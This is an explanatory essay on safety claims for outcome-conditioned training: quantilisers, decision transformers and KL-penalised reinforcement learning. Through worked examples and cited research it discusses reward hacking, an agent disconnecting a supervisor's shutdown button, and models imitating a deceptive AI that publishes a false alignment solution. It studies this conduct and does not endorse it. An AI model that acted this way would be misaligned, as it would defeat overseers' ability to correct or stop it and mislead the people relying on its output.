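Suppose a cleaning robot gets points for tidying a room quickly and loses none for breaking vases. Reinforcement learning would teach it to knock vases over whenever that saved time. A model trained on recordings of people who avoided the vases, even when they worked fast, would avoid them too when asked for a high score, although the score doesn't reward this.

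*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* similarly argues that conditioning on an outcome favours the most likely ways of reaching it over the most effective ones. In its example, a request for a lot of paperclips produces someone who buys them from a shop rather than a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

A robot that trains on fixed recordings also can't break anything while it learns. But plain behaviour cloning has both of these advantages too. The further claim for outcome labels is that they can raise the score above that of the recorded people while keeping most of the safety.

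### How far each method moves from the data

In a simple example, a behaviour policy makes a single choice between three actions, which score 0, 5 and 10. It takes them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, so it averages 1.75 points. A developer who wants a higher average could ask a return-conditioned model for a score of 10.

Another option is a quantiliser, an agent that samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of behaviour. With q at 30%, it draws at random from the recordings that scored 5 or 10, which make up 30% of the data. The developer could also keep every recording and weight each one by exp(return/5), using the formula that Kumar and colleagues derived.

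| Policy | Takes the 0 | Takes the 5 | Takes the 10 | Average score | Largest increase in any action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.75 | None |
| Sampling the top 30% | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 5.83 | 3.3 times |
| Weighting by exp(return/5) | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 4.06 | 4.2 times |
| Requesting 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 20 times |

The last column matters because some actions do harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose that in 1% of all the recordings, someone scored 10 in a way that caused damage. The quantiliser would cause this damage 3.3% of the time, exponential weighting would cause it 4.2% of the time, and requesting a score of 10 would cause it 20% of the time.

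A quantiliser, which samples from the top fraction q of the behaviour policy's actions, takes any action at most 1/q times as often as that policy does. This limit covers every action, so the developer does not need to know which ones are harmful. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that sampling from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the behaviour policy. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

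Taylor also showed that quantilising is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low. In the example, exponential weighting makes one action 4.2 times as common and averages 4.06 points. A quantiliser that made no action more than 4.2 times as common would average 6.06.

A request for 10 is a quantiliser with q at 5%, because 5% of the recordings scored 10. The Bayes formula gives a similar limit for any single choice. If a share p of the recordings reached an outcome, requesting it makes no action more than 1/p times as common as in the recordings. How safe a request is therefore depends on how many people in the data achieved it. A user can keep a decision transformer close to its data by requesting returns above, say, the 70th percentile of those recorded.

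The limit applies to one draw, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires the same rare action ten times in a row. An agent that quantilises each choice separately with q at 30% can make the disaster about 170,000 times as likely. Sampling whole episodes avoids this, and a return label describes a whole episode. But in a game of chance, a decision transformer conditions on the requested return again after every piece of bad luck, so the increases can still multiply.

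Taylor's approach also addresses an old worry that an agent seeking only a good enough score might build a maximiser to get it. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if hardly anyone in the trusted data does.

### The link with penalised reinforcement learning

Exponential weighting is also the ideal result of a common form of reinforcement learning. Developers who train a language model on a score often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training then tries to maximise

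J(π) = (average return of π) − β × KL(π ‖ μ)

where μ is the original policy, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for whole trajectories and any β, with exp(R/β) as the factor for a return of R. If π* is the policy with these weights and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the objective can also take the form

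J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* has the highest value.

In the three-action example, β is 5 and Z is about 1.749, which gives a maximum value of 2.80. Cloning has a value of 1.75, the quantiliser has −0.19, and a request for 10 has −4.98. The last two collect more points than cloning, but the penalty for moving away from the data distribution is larger than the gain.

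So reinforcement learning can stay closer to the data than imitation does. With this penalty, an ideal learner stays much closer to the recorded behaviour than a decision transformer conditioned on the best recorded score. Safety depends on how strongly a method favours high scores, not on whether it is classed as imitation or reinforcement learning.

Exponential weighting can still fail badly when a very rare action has a very high score. Suppose a fourth action appears once in a million recordings and scores 100. Its weight is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the weighted policy takes it more than 99% of the time. The quantiliser takes it at most 3.3 times in a million. If the score of 100 came from a fault in the scoring program, the quantiliser would almost never exploit the fault. For this reason, some supporters of outcome-conditioned training prefer to set requests by percentile.

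### Scores that measure the wrong thing

People in the recordings can also get high scores by reward hacking. The next table shows each policy's true average in the three-action example under different assumptions about the recordings that scored 10.

| Policy | All the 10s are genuine | All are cheats worth 0 | All are cheats worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1.75 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| Sampling the top 30% | 5.83 | 4.17 | −12.5 |
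| Weighting by exp(return/5) | 4.06 | 1.94 | −19.2 |
| Requesting 10 | 10 | 0 | −100 |

The quantiliser does best when the cheats are merely worthless, because most of its choices copy the honest players who scored 5. When the cheats do serious damage, every method that favours high scores does worse than cloning. Staying close to the data is safe only if the data contains so little serious harm that the developer could accept several times as much.

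Designing a better score rarely rules out the problem, because some policy can hack almost any useful score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. The paper proves that, when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a score can be unhackable only if either the score or the true goal is constant.

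The remaining option is to restrict the policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study scores that correlate with the true goal under a base policy but stop correlating when an agent optimises them. They show in theory that keeping the agent close to the base policy can prevent reward hacking, and their method for doing so reduced it in four realistic settings. This supports staying close to trusted behaviour in general, but does not show that outcome labels are a good way to do it.

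Sampling from many high scorers also helps when the score is wrong in only a few places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)* gives the example of a robot that might get a falsely high reward in the shower. A quantilising robot first explores everywhere, then picks at random among all the places with a high observed reward. Suppose 20 of 100 places deserve their high reward and another four have a falsely high one. The quantilising robot then has at most a one-in-six chance of picking a place with a false reward, whereas a maximiser would always pick one if the false rewards were the highest. The protection disappears if the false high scores outnumber the genuine ones.

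Language models' answers are often scored by people, who can be fooled. The highest-rated answers may be those that best flatter the rater or hide their mistakes. Asking the model for an answer with a rating that good answers regularly receive, rather than the maximum, reduces this risk but does not remove it, since some flattering answers will have received the same rating.

A label can also record only what someone observed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. A user who wants the diamond to be safe can only request a future in which the camera still shows it. That request also fits a future in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera.

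Whoever designs the score decides which behaviour counts as high-scoring for everyone who uses the model. Chen and colleagues' warning about people with bad intentions applies even if the model never departs from its training data, because such a person could give high scores to the most harmful recordings.

### Quantilisers on tasks with a flawed score

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilising has a guarantee and then tested it. He divides an action's true value into the measured score and an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part is never positive and costs the recorded people k points on average, then

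true average of the quantiliser ≥ its measured average − k/q

In the column where the cheats are worth nothing, the score overstates each cheat's value by 10 points. Cheats make up 5% of the recordings, so k is 0.5. The guarantee is therefore 5.83 − 0.5/0.3, or 4.17, which is exactly what the quantiliser gets.

The guarantee weakens when unmeasured effects can also be good. Suppose slow cleaners water the plants, fast ones break vases, and the benefits and harms cancel out across the recordings. A quantiliser drops the slow cleaners and keeps the fast ones. Carey shows that if the unmeasured benefits could be unlimited but the harms could not, either plain imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilising. If both could be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

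He tested quantilisers on three tasks, each with a score that an agent could raise without doing what the designer wanted.

| Task | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | What reinforcement learning produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel forward | The robot leaned forward and fell over |
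| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | The agent trapped the ball there indefinitely |

The quantilisers cloned the highest-scoring human recordings from pools of 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. On all three tasks, they got higher true scores than reinforcement learning, which got high measured scores but low true ones.

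The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable, although Carey reports in the abstract that quantilising beat the baselines. On Hopper, imitating the top 1% did substantially better than imitating everyone, but imitating larger fractions brought little improvement. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score.

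Carey suggests that quantilisers can do worse in practice than in theory because they have only a sample of recordings instead of the full distribution, and because the network copies that sample imperfectly. His results are good evidence that imitating high scorers is safer than maximising a flawed score, but much weaker evidence that it improves on imitating everyone.

### The shutdown game

Raymond D's *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (2024) applies the argument to an agent's off switch. An agent plays an Atari game while a supervisor watches. In 1% of games, the supervisor presses a button that ends the agent's play and sets its reward to zero. The agent can disconnect the button at any time without giving up a move.

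The policy with the highest average score disconnects the button immediately, and ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to learn that policy. A decision transformer instead predicts what a high-scoring player would do. If few recorded players touched the button, then few high scorers touched it, so the model will usually leave it alone.

How far this holds depends on how much the button matters. Suppose a fraction d of the recorded players disconnect it, and the supervisor shuts down a fraction s of the rest. Half of all the players who avoid a shutdown get a high score. By the Bayes formula, a model asked for a high score disconnects the button with probability

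d / (d + (1 − d) × (1 − s))

The share of surviving players who score high cancels out. With d at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Shutdown rate if the button is left alone | How often the model disconnects it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% |
| 99.9% | 91.0% |

The low figures illustrate Raymond D's argument. With a shutdown rate of 10%, disconnecting the button would raise the chance of a high score from 45% to 50%, but the model disconnects it only slightly more often than the recorded players did.

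The high figures illustrate a point made in a comment on the post. If players very rarely succeed without disconnecting the button, most who succeed will have disconnected it, even if few players did so overall. The commenter concluded that decision transformers will seldom guard against rare threats but can learn to overcome an obstacle that blocks nearly every path to the goal.

This matches the limit on how much more common a request can make an action. At a shutdown rate of 10%, about 45% of the recordings score high, so requesting a high score can make an action at most 2.2 times as common. At a shutdown rate of 99.9%, only about 0.55% score high, and the limit rises to 182 times as common.

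The same agent could face both situations. Raymond D notes that the example would probably no longer hold if the supervisor needed two actions in a row to shut the agent down. A likely reason is that the first action would act as a warning. Leaving the button alone would lower the expected score only slightly before the warning, but once it came, almost every player who went on to score high would have disconnected the button.

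Raymond D also suggests lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's likely choices more likely and its unlikely ones less so. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. In the 10% case, this reduces disconnection from 1.1% to about 0.01%. In the 99.9% case, it raises disconnection from 91% to 99%, because disconnecting is the likely choice there.

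Another objection is that users may ask for a score higher than any in the data, for which the formula gives no answer. A model that had learned how shutdowns affect scores might infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button. Raymond D doubts this, since the model predicts what successful players do rather than what would cause success. But he accepts that how models generalise beyond their data is partly an empirical question.

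### Requests for implausibly good results

Many users of decision transformers set targets above any recorded return. The share of recordings that match such a target, p, is zero, so the 1/p limit no longer restricts anything. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises.

The problem is wider for language models because they learn from text by many kinds of author. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model that writes plans as a good and capable person would. Sampling one plan is about as safe and useful as asking a person. Sampling 100 plans and keeping the best gives better results, but it takes 100 times the computation and can make any particular bad plan up to 100 times as likely. According to the post, some of the highest-rated plans might be ones that a deceptive AI would write while posing as a human expert.

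A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter thought the greater danger was that the training data were never safe.

Hubinger and colleagues explain that a demanding request can change the kind of author a model imitates, because the better a result is, the less likely it is that a human produced it. In 1990, a person who found a record of an exceptionally strong chess game could assume that people had played it, but in 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly involved a computer player.

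A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the likely author can change from a human to an AI as the requested quality rises. Suppose one research article in 1,000 has an AI author. If 10% of human articles and 50% of AI articles are good, a good article has about a 0.5% chance of coming from the AI. Now suppose one human article in a million and one AI article in ten are breakthroughs. A breakthrough then has a 99% chance of coming from the AI, and a model asked for one will mostly write as it expects an AI to write.

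Imitating high scorers is dangerous if some of the authors the model imagines are misaligned AIs. Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a request for a complete solution to AI alignment. A misaligned AI might publish a false solution designed to manipulate its readers, and the model could produce something similar. To do this, the model would only need to understand that such an AI could exist and what it might try to do. It would not need examples of one in its training data or superhuman ability of its own.

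The paper illustrates the first step with a version of GPT-3.5 that ended an article on the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues caution that later training might have made this model more likely to describe itself as an AI. They also mention the less worrying possibility that a model asked for an unusually good result might predict what would be written in a world where human research had advanced further, which would make the result less surprising.

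One remedy is to label each training document with its true date and web address, so that a developer could then request text from a trusted source. Hubinger and colleagues' basic proposal was to ask the model for work by people in a world without advanced AI. They also considered removing from the training data the facts that make a request implausible, though the model might then learn to predict the filtering. Despite these problems, they regarded careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

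### Retraining can make rare behaviour normal

A model that copies people is unlikely to do much better than the best of them. Developers can try to get past this limit by retraining it on its own attempts, as the online decision transformer does. Supporters hope this can raise the score gradually while keeping some of the safety of imitation, but each round replaces some of the human behaviour that made the model safe.

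In the shutdown game, suppose the developer always asks for a high score and retrains the model only on its latest games. With a shutdown rate of 10%, players who disconnect the button do slightly better, so they make up a slightly larger share of the high scorers each round. Disconnection rises from 1% to 1.1% after one round, to 7.7% after 20 and to just over half after 44. A commenter on Raymond D's post predicted this gradual rise. The rise is also consistent with Douglas and colleagues' proof that repeated training on wins leads to an optimal policy, because the optimal policy here disconnects the button.

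One proposed safeguard is to keep a fixed share of human recordings in the training data. This can limit a strategy with a small advantage, but not an overwhelming one. If half the recordings always come from the original players, disconnection in the 10% case levels off at about 1.2%. At a shutdown rate of 99.9%, the same mixture makes almost no difference, and disconnection still rises above 99%.

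Researchers who discussed the idea in 2022 disagreed about how suddenly a reward hack would spread. In one of their examples, the program stores 10,000 games and asks the model to play like the top 5%. The model then happens to find a hack that scores far higher than any earlier game. Optimists expect the model to change only slightly, because a model that always used the hack would wrongly predict 499 of the 500 games in the top 5%. On this view, the hack would spread over several rounds, so people could notice it and intervene.

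The critic replied that a single extreme score could change the model's estimate of the possible scores. If scores had always been near 100 and one game scored 10,000, the model might estimate that the top 5% of scores lay far above 100 and start attempting the hack at once. The answer was that the program would calculate the target from the stored games, not from the model's estimate, and one extreme score among 10,000 games hardly moves the 95th percentile.

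That answer seems right for a model that reproduces its data accurately, but the hack would still spread quickly. Suppose each round replaces all 10,000 games. After the first hacked game, a model that copies the top 500 uses the hack in one game in 500, which gives about 20 hacked games in the next round. Those make up 4% of the new top 500, so the following round has about 400. The round after that has about 8,000, and from then on every game in the top 5% uses the hack. People would have one or two rounds to notice. Replacing fewer games at a time would give them longer.

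Real networks may change less smoothly than this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents of different abilities in four environments with flawed scores. More capable agents often had higher measured scores and lower true ones. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once ability passed a certain level, and the true score fell sharply. It is unknown whether retraining by imitation would avoid such jumps.

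### Which of these claims have experiments tested?

Supporters of outcome-conditioned training proposed a direct test in 2022, using small simulated rooms made of squares, called gridworlds. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can also put a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The developer would train a model to imitate people who water the tomatoes properly, then retrain it on its own high-scoring attempts. The test would measure how soon the bucket trick appears and how quickly it spreads, compared with reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The proposal also included checking how soon a model finds a known way to get unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert.

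Nobody seems to have published these comparisons or trained a decision transformer on the shutdown game. Carey's experiments come closest, but he trained his quantilisers only once, on human recordings, so the experiments couldn't measure drift. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the gridworlds into text-based tasks for language models but didn't test outcome-conditioned training on them.

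*Echo Chamber (2025)* compared the reinforcement learning method PPO with expert iteration, which repeatedly samples correct answers from a model and trains on them. On maths problems, expert iteration changed the format of a small model's answers more slowly than PPO but consistently solved fewer problems. The format may have changed more slowly because each round started again from the original model. Amin and colleagues also restarted from their general model when training robots, to limit drift. These results are indirect evidence that imitation can slow drift while reducing performance, but the drift in *Echo Chamber* was towards a particular answer format rather than a harmful strategy.
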